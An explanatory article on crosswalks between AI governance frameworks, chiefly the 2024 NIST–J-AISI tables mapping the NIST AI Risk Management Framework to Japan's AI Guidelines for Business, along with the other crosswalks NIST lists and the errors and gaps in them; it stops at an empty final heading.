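# Crosswalks between AI governance frameworks: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

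## What a crosswalk is, and the two frameworks compared

A crosswalk is a table that links provisions or concepts in one framework to those in another. Governments, standards bodies and trade associations have published many documents on how to govern artificial intelligence, each with its own vocabulary and numbering. A crosswalk lets someone who knows one of them find the matching passages in another. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) published a crosswalk, in two parts, between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business (AI GfB). Both frameworks are voluntary and cover many of the same topics, but they are structured quite differently.

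The row below, slightly shortened, comes from NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, the second of the two parts. It is about taking an AI system out of service.

| AI RMF references | Topic | AI GfB references | Similarities and differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.7, Manage 2.4 | Decommission | Appendix 5.A.U-7.i, Appendix 5.A.U-7.ii | AI RMF: mechanisms and responsibilities for decommissioning systems safely. AI GfB: disclosure of information to stakeholders after use ends. |

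The codes on the left are numbered outcomes in the American framework, and the Japanese codes point to advice for businesses that use AI. A company that already retires its systems in line with Govern 1.7 can see from this row where to look in the Japanese text, and that the advice there is instead about what to tell people afterwards.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) took its formal definition of a crosswalk from NIST. A footnote in its slides on current and planned work, *AISIの取り組み状況と今後の取り組み予定* (2024), defines a crosswalk as a mapping of the provisions of laws, regulations, standards and frameworks to subcategories, which helps organisations prioritise activities and outcomes and so conform. The footnote credits NIST's *Crosswalks* (2020), a page of the Privacy Framework, which is NIST's separate tool for managing privacy risk. The subcategories on that page are the Privacy Framework's,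 and contributors have mapped documents such as California's consumer privacy law and the EU's data protection regulation to them.

On the same page, NIST warns organisations not to assume that carrying out the Privacy Framework's activities means they have met the provisions of the source document. J-AISI omits this warning from its footnote. The warning matters because people want both interoperability and equivalence from a crosswalk. Interoperability means an organisation can work under two frameworks without doing everything twice. Equivalence is the stronger claim that meeting one framework counts as meeting the other. The definition supports interoperability, and J-AISI's slides accordingly describe the US–Japan table as an aid to it.

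### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of the AI RMF in January 2023. The OECD policy database entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the framework as non-binding and voluntary, so it creates no legal duty by itself.

NIST divided AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025), from the American standards committee INCITS, reproduces NIST's wording for Govern and Map. Govern means that an organisation has a culture of risk management, and Map means that it has recognised a system's context and identified the related risks. In Measure, the organisation analyses and assesses those risks, and in Manage it ranks them and acts on them.

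Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories, the smallest numbered outcomes in the framework. An unsigned web summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* (2026), counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories. INCITS's *ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF Crosswalk* (2025) describes the category Govern 1 as the outcome that an organisation's policies, processes, procedures and practices for AI risk "are in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". Its subcategory Govern 1.5 appears in a NIST-hosted crosswalk to the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation achieves Govern 1.5 when it has planned ongoing monitoring and periodic review of its risk management and has clearly defined who does what and how often the review happens. NIST does not set the interval or name the job titles. Subcategories typically describe an outcome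 and leave the method open.

The Playbook, NIST's companion to the framework, suggests actions for each subcategory and tags them by topic. These tags are important for the comparison with Japan's guidelines. NIST explains that the AI RMF references beside each topic are the subcategories that the Playbook links to it. The sample row includes Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4 because the Playbook links them to the topic "Decommission".

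The AI RMF also contains a list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, the terminology half of the US–Japan work, sets them out with their definitions:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- resilience as well as security
- transparency and accountability
- interpretability and explainability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes managing harmful bias

Several of the definitions come from international standards. For example, a system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

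These characteristics are properties of an AI system, whereas the functions concern what an organisation does about the system. In NIST's concepts table, each characteristic has its own subcategory under the Measure function, in order from Measure 2.5 for validity and reliability to Measure 2.11 for fairness and bias. Most of the other subcategories listed are the same for all seven characteristics (Govern 1.2, Map 1.1 and so on), because they concern trustworthiness in general.

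The online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carries a notice that a revised version is in progress. According to the notice, the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In 2026, NIST's main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still described the revision as under way.

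### The AI Guidelines for Business

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) wrote the AI GfB together with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) by merging three earlier guidelines, on AI research and development, on the use of AI, and on governance. In the preface to *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), the ministries call the result "non-binding soft law" and give their reasons: legislation lags behind the technology, and detailed obligations might inhibit innovation.

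MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) lists NIST's AI RMF 1.0 among the documents behind the common guiding principles, alongside texts from the OECD, the EU and UNESCO. The two frameworks are therefore not independent, and some of their similarities predate any crosswalk between them.

Japan's guidelines have a main part and nine appendices. The main part covers the values at stake (the "why") and the efforts businesses should make (the "what"), while the appendices cover how to carry out those efforts. The last three appendices exist only in Japanese.

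MIC and METI address three kinds of actor:

- An AI developer builds AI models and systems, and the term includes businesses that research AI.
- An AI provider incorporates AI systems into applications, products or business processes and supplies them to others as services.
- An AI business user uses an AI system or service in its own business.

One company can hold two or three of these roles at once. The guidelines do not cover people who use AI outside business, or the companies and individuals who supply data. The ministries treat whoever develops, provides or uses the AI as responsible for the data.

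Part 1 of the main text gives definitions. Part 2 is for everyone, and Parts 3, 4 and 5 add points for developers, providers and business users respectively. The crosswalk repeatedly cites three sections of Part 2.

Part 2.C contains the ten common guiding principles. Each actor is to carry out seven of them itself: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. It is to pursue the other three in cooperation with society: education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. In the provisional English translation, the wording gets weaker down the list. Businesses "should" respect human rights and avoid harm. From fairness to accountability, the usual wording is "it is important that" they act, and for the last three they are "expected to". Each principle also has more specific points. Accountability, for example, includes appointing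 a responsible person and keeping documents for a set period.

**Part 2.D** includes the principles of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 under Japanese leadership. Eleven of them (I to XI) come from a text for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. They include identifying vulnerabilities after deployment (II), reporting publicly on capabilities and limitations (III) and sharing information about incidents (IV). The guidelines extend these eleven to all actors "when and as relevant and appropriate". A twelfth principle concerns trustworthy and responsible use.

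**Part 2.E** is about running AI governance inside a business. The ministries recommend what they call agile governance, a cycle that a company repeats as conditions change:

1. Analyse the benefits and risks of the system and the environment around it.
2. Decide whether to go ahead and, if so, set governance goals.
3. Design and operate a management system to reach those goals, and be open about it with outside stakeholders.
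4. Monitor and evaluate whether the management system works, and improve it.
5. Repeat the analysis when outside conditions such as regulation change, and review the goals.

This is the section closest in kind to the AI RMF, since its subject is a process inside an organisation.

The Japanese codes refer to passages in the AI Guidelines for Business. Part 2.C.4 is the fourth common guiding principle, privacy, and Part 2.E.4 is the fourth step of the governance cycle. Appendix 2 expands on the governance cycle, while Appendices 3, 4 and 5 are for developers, providers and business users respectively. In "Appendix 5.A.U-7.i", the U stands for business user, the 7 for the seventh principle (accountability), and the i for the first item under it, explanation to relevant stakeholders. The sample row on decommissioning cites this passage on accountability, which is why the Japanese side of the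 row is about disclosure.

### Versions, the 2025 Act and J-AISI

MIC and METI treat the guidelines as a living document and have issued four versions. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) gives the dates of the first three, and Kitahama Partners, also a law firm, gives the date of the fourth in its *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026).

- Version 1.0: 19 April 2024
- Version 1.01: 22 November 2024
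- Version 1.1: 28 March 2025
- Version 1.2: 31 March 2026

Both halves of the crosswalk predate version 1.01, and the second links to the announcement of version 1.0 by METI (2024). The ten principles had the same names then as in version 1.2.

Japan's AI law, usually called the AI Promotion Act, came into full effect in September 2025. It has no penalties, as Tech Jack Solutions' *Japan Updates AI Business Guidelines to v1.01* notes, and the guideline the government issued under it in December 2025 also encourages voluntary effort. The AI GfB predate the Act and remain soft law alongside it.

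J-AISI, the Japanese partner in the crosswalk, was set up in February 2024 and is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2024* (2025), its annual report, describes a supporting role in which it studies AI safety and evaluation methods for the government, gathers information from industry and universities, and works with its counterparts abroad. The Cabinet Office and the ministries set the policy. The institute was small, with about 30 staff in January 2025, but it was well placed to work on the crosswalk because it had joined the secretariat that maintains the AI GfB and, in July 2024, had published a Japanese translation of the AI RMF after checking the process with the US government.

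### Why the two are hard to line up

NIST wrote one set of outcomes for any organisation that deals with AI. MIC and METI wrote principles for everyone and separate advice for developers, providers and users. A crosswalk between them has to link statements of different kinds. It is much easier to check whether a company has assigned the roles that Govern 1.5 calls for than whether it has respected human dignity, a point under the first Japanese principle. The more concrete Japanese points, such as those on the responsible person and stored documents, come close to NIST's style.

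The division by actor causes another problem. Both Japanese references in the decommissioning row are to the appendix for business users. A developer can't tell from the row alone whether the Japanese guidelines have nothing for developers on the subject or put the relevant advice under another heading, such as safety.

Differences in vocabulary also make the frameworks harder to compare. NIST separates transparency from explainability and interpretability, while the Japanese ministries, MIC and METI, use "transparency" broadly for everything to do with disclosing information, including explainability. The ministries note this difference in a footnote and add that countries also differ on who must disclose, what, and for what purpose.

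The Japanese guidelines also repeat their principles. A principle appears in Part 2, again for particular actors in Parts 3 to 5, and again with examples in the appendices, so one idea can come up in a dozen or more places. On privacy, NIST's table matches 7 AI RMF subcategories with 39 separate references to the Japanese guidelines.

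## How the Japan–NIST crosswalk was made and what it found

Work on the crosswalk began in January 2024, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). J-AISI itself was founded on 14 February, and the ministries did not publish version 1.0 of the Japanese guidelines until 19 April. There was probably a draft to work from, because a footnote in MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0* (2024) still describes the founding of J-AISI as a plan.

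Crosswalk 1, on terminology, came out less than two weeks after the guidelines. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) dates it to 30 April and Crosswalk 2, on concepts, to 18 September. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a public list of crosswalks to the AI RMF, dates each a day earlier, probably because of the time difference.

In slides from October 2024, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) explains why a second crosswalk was needed. For the first, it had compared definitions in the main texts of the two frameworks and found them similar, but it thought it still had to check how each side used the terms in context. This seems right, because two organisations can agree on a definition and still ask businesses for quite different things under that heading. From May to August, J-AISI therefore worked through the appendices as well, topic by topic.

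### Crosswalk 1: definitions side by side

Crosswalk 1 has two columns. The left column lists NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and defines their terms. The right column gives the Japanese definitions of the same terms, where there are any, along with notes and a list of the guidelines' principles that cover the subject. There is no column for similarities and differences, so readers have to compare the wording themselves. The table below paraphrases seven of the entries in NIST's copy.

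| Term | AI RMF | AI GfB |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A system keeps up its performance in a variety of circumstances | The same, plus avoiding badly wrong decisions about unrelated events |
| Safety | A system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | A business should not harm the lives, bodies and property of stakeholders |
| Security | Protection mechanisms maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability | The same three aims, through measures that are reasonable for current technology |
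| Accuracy | Results are close to the true values, or to values accepted as true | The AI works satisfactorily for the requirements |
| Resilience | A system withstands unexpected adverse events or changes | No clear mention |
| Explainability | A representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation | No definition |
| Privacy | Norms and practices that help to safeguard autonomy, identity and dignity | No definition |

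Robustness is the closest match between the two frameworks. NIST defines safety, transparency and fairness as properties of a system, while the Japanese ministries define them as duties of a business. The two definitions of safety cover the protection of much the same things, but the Japanese one leaves out the environment. One of the points listed beneath it does cover the environment, along with people's minds.

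The two frameworks' definitions of accuracy are less alike than the shared term suggests. Japan's definition is based on whether a system meets its requirements, while NIST's is based on how close the results are to the truth, whatever the buyer asked for. If a buyer accepts a spam filter that misclassifies one message in twenty, the filter is accurate under the Japanese definition despite those errors.

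The Japanese guidelines cover validation, explainability, interpretability and privacy but don't define them. Privacy protection is one of the ten common guiding principles, and improving explainability and interpretability is a numbered point under transparency. In place of a definition of validation, Crosswalk 1 cites another point under transparency, that businesses should keep their systems verifiable where necessary and technically possible.

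Resilience is a more serious gap. NIST's idea is that a system should keep working through a shock or, if it cannot, "degrade safely and gracefully". According to Crosswalk 1, the Japanese guidelines focus instead on security and recognise that nobody can remove every vulnerability.

The American side has gaps too. NIST's column has a heading for "Accountable & Transparent" but defines only transparency. The Japanese column defines accountability at some length as taking actual and legal responsibility for AI, as distinct from disclosing information. NIST goes into more detail on bias, distinguishing systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive types. The ministries don't categorize bias, but ask businesses to judge whether the biases they can't avoid are acceptable, given human rights and the diversity of cultures.

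The last entry covers four terms that the Japanese guidelines define and the AI RMF does not: human-centric, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. Under the human-centric principle, businesses must not violate the human rights that Japan's constitution guarantees or that are internationally recognised, and the ministries derive everything else in the guidelines from this. Fair competition and innovation are closer to economic policy, since a company could manage the risks of its AI very well without promoting either.

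### Crosswalk 2: 39 topics

Crosswalk 2 has four columns. The topics and the AI RMF subcategories beside them come from the NIST Playbook. The Japanese side identified the passages in its own guidelines that address each topic. The last column contains observations on how the two frameworks agree or differ, and NIST does not name their author.

This method compares the frameworks in one direction, from each American topic to any Japanese text that deals with it. All 72 AI RMF subcategories appear in at least one row, but the Japanese guidelines appear only where they touch on something in the Playbook.

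The last column reads "No differences noted" in 33 of the crosswalk's 39 rows and describes a difference in the other six. According to a footnote, the phrase means that the comparison turned up no major conceptual differences on the topic, and "it does not imply that no differences are present". The 33 rows therefore don't amount to 85% agreement.

The amount of text behind each of the 33 rows also varies widely. For privacy, the Japanese side found dozens of relevant passages. For risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation will accept, it found one passage in an appendix to match with seven AI RMF subcategories. For "Risky Emergent Behavior", it cited only the principle of security to match with five subcategories. All three rows have the same three words in the last column and no explanation, so a reader can't tell how thorough each match is without opening both documents.

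In four of the six rows with a difference, both frameworks cover the topic and one of them goes further:

- **Adversarial attacks.** Both frameworks treat deliberate attacks as a risk. NIST also stresses red teaming, in which testers attack a system in order to find its weaknesses.
- **Deployment.** Both stress regular monitoring once a system is in use. The Japanese guidelines also suggest incentives for reporting problems.
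- **Diversity and interdisciplinarity.** Both want a diverse group of people to work on AI risks. NIST also wants expertise from several disciplines.
- **Drift.** Both recognise that an AI system may drift, which roughly means that it performs worse as conditions move away from those it was built for. NIST also stresses regular monitoring to detect this and respond to it.

These differences are modest, and J-AISI was already working on one of them, red teaming. A week after Crosswalk 2, it published a guide to red teaming, which it says is based partly on the crosswalk. Japanese businesses can therefore find official advice on red teaming, but the crosswalk doesn't refer to it because the table covers only the AI GfB.

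### Decommissioning and pre-trained models

The row on decommissioning is the only one of the six that records no common ground. A bank retiring a credit-scoring model, for example, could follow either framework's advice properly and neglect the other's. To satisfy Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4, it would need a procedure for shutting the model down and someone in charge of it, while the Japanese advice would have it tell the people concerned what they need to know once the model is no longer in use.

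The row on pre-trained models has the longest observation in the table. A pre-trained model is one that somebody has already trained, often another company, and that a business then builds on. NIST wants organisations to monitor such models and gives seven reasons for concern:

- privacy
- bias
- security
- unanticipated effects
- greater statistical uncertainty
- difficulty with reproducing results
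- doubts about scientific validity

It also wants them to identify and document their internal controls for evaluating technology from third parties.

The Japanese guidelines take up one of these seven concerns, security, in more detail. Their measures include checks on a model's reliability, attention to how it learns, and conventional defences against vulnerabilities. They also include detecting, preventing and removing poisoning, which is tampering with a model or its training data so that the model misbehaves.

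A company that follows only the AI RMF knows to watch for security problems, among other things, but gets less help with poisoning. If it follows only these Japanese passages, it may defend its model well without ever checking whether the model is biased or its results are reproducible. The guidelines might have advice on bias elsewhere, since fairness is one of their principles, but the row on pre-trained models doesn't refer to it.

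The crosswalk is most useful here because the observation is specific enough for a compliance officer who already works with one framework to turn it into a short list of extra tasks. Few of the other rows are specific enough to use this way.

### Checking the tables for consistency

Crosswalk 2 lists Govern 1.7 in two rows with conflicting results. The row on decommissioning shows a clear difference between the frameworks, but the row on governance is marked "No differences noted".

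The governance row contains all 19 subcategories of the Govern function, from legal requirements to suppliers. On the Japanese side, it cites all of Part 2.E and Appendix 2, among other passages. A major conceptual difference would be surprising at that level of generality, since both documents call for companies to govern their AI. The row doesn't show how the Japanese guidelines compare with any particular subcategory.

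The six rows with differences contain 14 different subcategories, including Govern 1.7, and every one also appears in at least one row with no differences noted. For example, Manage 2.4, the other subcategory in the decommissioning row, is also in the rows on risk response and risky emergent behaviour, neither of which records a difference. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because the observations are about topics and the Playbook gives many subcategories several topics. But it means readers can't safely look up a subcategory and read across one row, as they would probably want to. They have to find every row that contains the subcategory.

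The two crosswalks are also in some tension. Crosswalk 2 lists "No differences noted" for privacy, explainability and resilience, although Crosswalk 1 had found no Japanese definition of privacy or explainability and no clear mention of resilience. The results for privacy and explainability are compatible, because the guidelines discuss both in many places without defining them, and Crosswalk 2 was meant to look beyond definitions.

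The discrepancy over resilience is harder to explain. Crosswalk 2 puts resilience in the same row as security, on which the two frameworks are close, and makes no separate observation about it. Crosswalk 1 is the better guide on this point, because a reader who saw only Crosswalk 2 would conclude that the Japanese guidelines treat resilience much as NIST does.

The same row seems to contain a wrong reference. For "Secure and Resilient", the Japanese side cited Part 2.C.8, the eighth common guiding principle, but Crosswalk 1 lists security as the fifth principle and education and literacy as the eighth. Other rows of Crosswalk 2 use the usual numbering, with safety as Part 2.C.2 and privacy as Part 2.C.4. Two of the appendix references in the security row also have a 5 where the principle number goes.

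Some of the Japanese material has no row in the crosswalk. Of the four terms that only the Japanese guidelines define, human-centric is reasonably well covered, with eight rows citing the principle. Education and literacy overlaps with the row on training. Fair competition and innovation have no row, and none of the 39 rows cites their principles, Part 2.C.9 and Part 2.C.10. The closest citation is to Appendix 3.A.D-10.i, whose number places it under the innovation principle. It appears in the rows on safety and on validity and reliability, where few people would look for it.

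These omissions follow from the method. Because the crosswalk took its topics from the Playbook, it had no place for anything Japan asks for and NIST doesn't, unless that fit under an American heading. If the comparison had started from the ten Japanese principles, fair competition and innovation would have had their own rows, presumably with little or nothing on the American side. An organisation moving from the AI RMF to the Japanese guidelines should therefore read the list of principles as well as the table.

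Readers will need version 1.0 of the guidelines to follow the crosswalk's references. In mid-2026, the crosswalk's two parts from 2024 were still Japan's only entries on NIST's list.

### J-AISI's list of eight differences

The account of the results by the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) doesn't match the published table. In its October 2024 slides, J-AISI reports no large differences in how the two frameworks use the main terms, but slight differences of emphasis on eight of them. The NIST-hosted table lists six. Five topics are on both lists: adversarial attacks, decommissioning, diversity, drift and pre-trained models. The table below shows the four topics that are on only one list, as well as diversity, because the two accounts give different descriptions of how the frameworks differ on it.

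| Topic | NIST-hosted Crosswalk 2 | J-AISI's slides |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The AI GfB also suggest incentives for reporting problems | Not on the list |
| Continual improvement | No differences noted | The AI RMF is about improving AI systems; the AI GfB also cover improving the management system |
| Continuous monitoring | No differences noted | The AI RMF is about monitoring AI systems; the AI GfB also cover monitoring the management system |
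| Risk culture | No differences noted | The AI RMF stresses organisational practices; the AI GfB stress fostering a culture of AI governance |
| Diversity | Both stress diversity among the people who manage AI risks; the AI RMF adds interdisciplinary expertise | The AI RMF stresses diversity and interdisciplinarity in managing risks; the AI GfB stress diversity among the people who benefit from AI |

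The entries on improvement and monitoring are useful because a company can check every week that its model still works and never check whether its committees, rules and review procedures do. J-AISI points out that the Japanese guidelines ask for both kinds of check, which fits the fourth step of their governance cycle, in which a business evaluates its management system. It is less clear that NIST's framework covers only the first kind, since Govern 1.5 calls for periodic review of the risk management process. But the Playbook tags Govern 1.5 for continuous monitoring and not for continual improvement, so the contrast may hold better for improvement.

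The disagreement over diversity matters more than the difference in the counts, because the two readings would lead a company to spend money on different things. According to the published table, a company that hires a varied team to assess its AI has done what both frameworks recommend. According to J-AISI's slides, it has done what NIST recommends, while the Japanese guidelines are chiefly concerned with whether a varied public benefits from the product. J-AISI's reading is at least plausible, since the Japanese references in that row include the principles of human-centric AI and fairness.

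The Japan AI Safety Institute repeated the list of eight topics in March 2025, six months after publication, with the same wording for each. Neither set of slides explains why the list doesn't match the table.

Two versions of Crosswalk 2 may be in circulation, though the limited evidence suggests otherwise. J-AISI hosts its own copies of both parts, with "ver1.0" in the file names, and its deputy director, Hiramoto (2024), linked to them in *241205AI safety initiative in Japan*. DataGuidance's *AI Safety Institute publishes NIST AI RMF and AI Guidelines for Business*, a short trade summary of J-AISI's release, includes the difference on deployment, which is in NIST's copy but missing from the slides, and mentions none of the three topics that appear only in the slides. However, the summary is not very reliable, because it confuses the rows on decommissioning and diversity and dates the release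 to 27 September.

J-AISI expects the differences to be useful when either country revises its framework. It also quotes a member of NIST's crosswalk staff, who found the examples of unequal emphasis persuasive and thought people who build or use AI systems would benefit from seeing some of the differences. Unfortunately for those people, three of J-AISI's eight differences are missing from the table that NIST's readers will find.

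## The other crosswalks to the NIST framework

The Japanese crosswalk is one of twelve entries on NIST's list. The other eleven link the AI RMF to international standards, foreign guidelines and testing frameworks, and documents by American policymakers, companies and academics.

NIST has wanted crosswalks since it launched the framework. In its roadmap for future work on the AI RMF, NIST puts alignment with international standards, including crosswalks to them, first among ten top priorities. It names six standards as examples, all published jointly by the international bodies ISO and IEC. By mid-2026, NIST's list of crosswalks covered three of the six (5338, 42001 and 42005) and two other ISO/IEC standards (5339 and 23894). NIST also wrote that outside organisations could do roadmap work independently and that its own part would depend on resources, which probably helps to explain why outsiders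 provided nine of the twelve crosswalks on the list.

### The listing rules

Anyone can ask NIST by email to list a crosswalk. NIST sets three conditions:

- The crosswalk maps elements of the AI RMF to a resource that people can use on the internet without charge.
- It reflects the contents of the AI RMF accurately.
- It does not include an advertisement for a product or service, or amount to one.

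It's hard to see how the entries for ISO/IEC standards meet the first condition, because ISO normally sells its standards.

NIST staff review submissions against these conditions before posting them. The accuracy condition covers only the NIST half of each row. The rules don't require a submitter to represent the other document correctly or find every relevant passage in it, and NIST says that listing a crosswalk isn't an endorsement. The quality of the other half therefore depends on whoever made the table. Often that is the organisation behind the other document, which should know its own text well but may want it to look close to the AI RMF.

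| Provider | What the crosswalk links to the AI RMF | Date on NIST's list |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | OECD Recommendation on AI, proposed EU AI Act and two US executive documents | 26 January 2023 |
| NIST | ISO/IEC 23894, final draft (superseded) | 26 January 2023 |
| NIST | Singapore's AI Verify | 10 October 2023 |
| IMDA (Singapore) | AI Verify, for generative AI | 28 May 2025 |
| J-AISI (Japan) | AI GfB | 29 April and 17 September 2024 |
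| TTA (Korea) | Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI | 23 December 2024 |
| INCITS | ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339 | 11 April 2024 |
| INCITS | ISO/IEC 42005 | 14 August 2025 |
| INCITS | ISO/IEC 23894 (revised) | 14 August 2025 |
| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001 | No date |
| BSA | BSA Framework to Build Trust in AI | 12 April 2023 |
| CLTC, UC Berkeley | A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for AI | 7 December 2023 |

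IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, TTA is Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, and BSA is a trade group for software companies. CLTC, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, provided a taxonomy that is broader than a table mapping one document to another. It connects properties of trustworthy AI with risk management and with the stages of an AI system's life cycle.

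In late June 2026, the newest entries on NIST's list were the two from August 2025, and NIST doesn't appear to have added any since. Other organisations have continued to make crosswalks outside the list. In September 2026, the software security group OWASP published one of the largest, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, which links 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks.

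### Coarse and fine mappings

These tables divide the AI RMF into units of very different sizes. The rows below, all about governance, are ordered from the coarsest unit to the finest. Where possible, they show Govern 1.3, the outcome that an organisation has a process for deciding how much risk management it needs, given its risk tolerance.

| Crosswalk | Unit of NIST's text | Sample row |
|---|---|---|
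| ISO/IEC 23894 (revised) | Function | Govern: clauses 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 with all its sub-clauses, 5.6 and 6.1 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Category | Govern 1: clauses 5.1, 5.10 and 5.12 |
| AI Verify (2023) | Category | Govern 1: 17 references under nine headings |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Subcategory | Govern 1.3: clauses 6.1.1, 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 |
| TTA guidebook | Subcategory | Govern 1.3: no equivalent item |
| AI Verify (2025) | Suggested action | GV-1.3-001: Safety 4.2.1 and 4.3.1 |

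The table for the OECD, EU and US executive documents doesn't fit on this scale, because NIST matched terms instead of provisions. It listed similar terms from the other documents beside its own seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, without article numbers. All four documents use nearly the same word for "safe". For "privacy-enhanced", the match in Executive Order 13960, on federal agencies' use of AI, is the much vaguer "Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values", which NIST also placed beside fairness. The table can show a policy official that the documents share most of their vocabulary, but it can't show a company what it would have to do to follow any of them.

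A mapping by function, like the one for the risk management standard ISO/IEC 23894, shows someone about to work on Govern which chapters of the standard to read. It is little help with a specific outcome, since Govern alone has 19 subcategories.

Companies use the AI Verify framework to test their AI systems and check the processes around them. The 2023 table, hosted by NIST (2023), links Govern 1 to references on transparency, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, human oversight and organisational considerations. Govern 1 has seven subcategories, including ones on legal requirements and decommissioning, but the table does not show which references belong to which subcategory. A company that has already run AI Verify can find the categories its results are relevant to, but it must match those results to subcategories itself.

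The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, attributes the many-to-many links to a difference in purpose. Its *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* says the AI RMF is for managing risk and AI Verify is for assessing a system and the practices around it. West, Hubbard and Friedman, who compared these two frameworks with ISO/IEC 42001, likewise found that such documents meet different needs, from risk management to testing and formal certification. IMDA and NIST left AI Verify's technical tests, its most practical part, out of the mapping. FPF explains that the AI RMF has no testing toolkit to match them with, although a company could still use the fairness tests as evidence for Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias.

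The heading "Organisational Considerations" is also odd, because it isn't one of the eleven principles that FPF lists for AI Verify and each of its six items appears beside exactly one NIST category. Singapore may have written these items to fill gaps it found while making the crosswalk. If so, the mapping changed AI Verify as well as comparing it with the NIST framework.

Microsoft's table for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, is better suited to specific tasks. For Govern 1.3, NIST's copy of the table lists the general clause on risk (6.1.1) and the clauses on AI risk assessment (6.1.2) and AI risk treatment (6.1.3). A company that runs its management system under the standard can go directly to the records it keeps for those clauses.

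Microsoft's table gives at least one link for each of the 72 subcategories but no comments, so a reader can't tell a close match from a loose one. Govern 1.7, on taking systems out of service safely, links only to guidance on "AI system operation and monitoring". The table also has some clerical errors. The code B.3.2 has the title "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row and "Management review inputs" in another, and Govern 5.2 appears twice with different links. NIST's listing rules don't cover errors like mislabelled ISO codes.

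IMDA's 2025 table is the most fine-grained, matching single NIST actions to single items in IMDA's frameworks (NIST, 2025). It covers the Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the AI RMF in which NIST suggests actions for the risks of generative AI. FPF notes that AI Verify did not cover generative AI at the time of the 2023 crosswalk. Govern 1.3 alone has seven actions, each with its own references, so a chatbot developer who wants to carry out one of them has to look up at most three Singaporean checks instead of 17.

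The detail is mostly on the American side, though. One item, Accountability 9.10.1, appears beside 19 actions across all four functions. It must be either very broad or a loose match for some of them, and the table has no comments to show which.

### Tables that show gaps

TTA made the most informative table on the list. Its guidebook is a set of 67 questions for people who develop AI products and services. The crosswalk that NIST (2024) hosts lists the matching NIST subcategories for each Korean question, and the matching questions for each of the 72 subcategories. TTA noted where it found no match.

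By a count of the entries, 19 of the 72 subcategories have no Korean equivalent, while only four of the 67 Korean questions have no American one. The gaps follow a pattern. The unmatched subcategories are largely about running an organisation:

- setting a risk tolerance
- keeping an inventory of AI systems
- retiring systems safely
- deciding whether a project should go ahead at all

The unmatched Korean questions cover technical work, such as plotting the training data to look for errors and checking whether developers have removed too many features from it. A company that followed only the Korean guidebook would probably have well-checked data but might have no procedure for shutting a system down.

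A table in one direction can't provide this information. For example, the Japanese principles on fair competition and innovation have no row in Crosswalk 2. NIST's copy of the Korean table also has asterisks on four links where the Korean question covers only part of a broader subcategory. One such question is whether a company has internal guidelines on AI governance. TTA linked it to Govern 6.1, on risks from third parties, in the half that starts from the Korean side. It left the link out of the other half, presumably because a company's guidelines may not deal with suppliers.

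Not all of TTA's links are convincing. It linked Measure 2.10, on privacy risk, to two questions about how developers select "protected attributes", which normally means characteristics such as sex or race. One of them comes under the guidebook's requirement on removing bias, and both seem to fit Measure 2.11, on fairness, better. They are the only Korean entries for Measure 2.10, so without them the guidebook would have 20 gaps instead of 19.

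INCITS also marks gaps. In its table for ISO/IEC 42005, 8 of the 19 categories have only a dash, including all four under Manage. This fits the standard's scope, which is assessing the impact of an AI system, not what to do afterwards. An organisation can see from the table that an impact assessment will help a good deal with Map 1, on context, which has seven matching clauses, but that it will need other guidance for Manage.

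The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339, on the life cycle of AI systems and on AI applications, consists mostly of diagrams and prose. Its one small table compares characteristics of trustworthiness. In NIST's copy, "safe" and "privacy-enhanced" have no counterpart in the ISO/IEC 5339 section on trustworthiness, and controllability, predictability and dependability have none among NIST's seven characteristics. INCITS states that the two accounts do not align exactly. The document is useful for understanding how the standards relate, but it is difficult to look anything up in it.

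None of the tables on NIST's list for standards or foreign frameworks grades every link. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which is not on the list, labels each link with a relationship such as "subset of" or "intersects with" and scores its strength. For example, the heading Govern 1 is a subset of one control with a score of 10 and intersects with another with a score of 8. The scores are judgements, but they let readers see which links the makers thought were weak.

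### How the tables age

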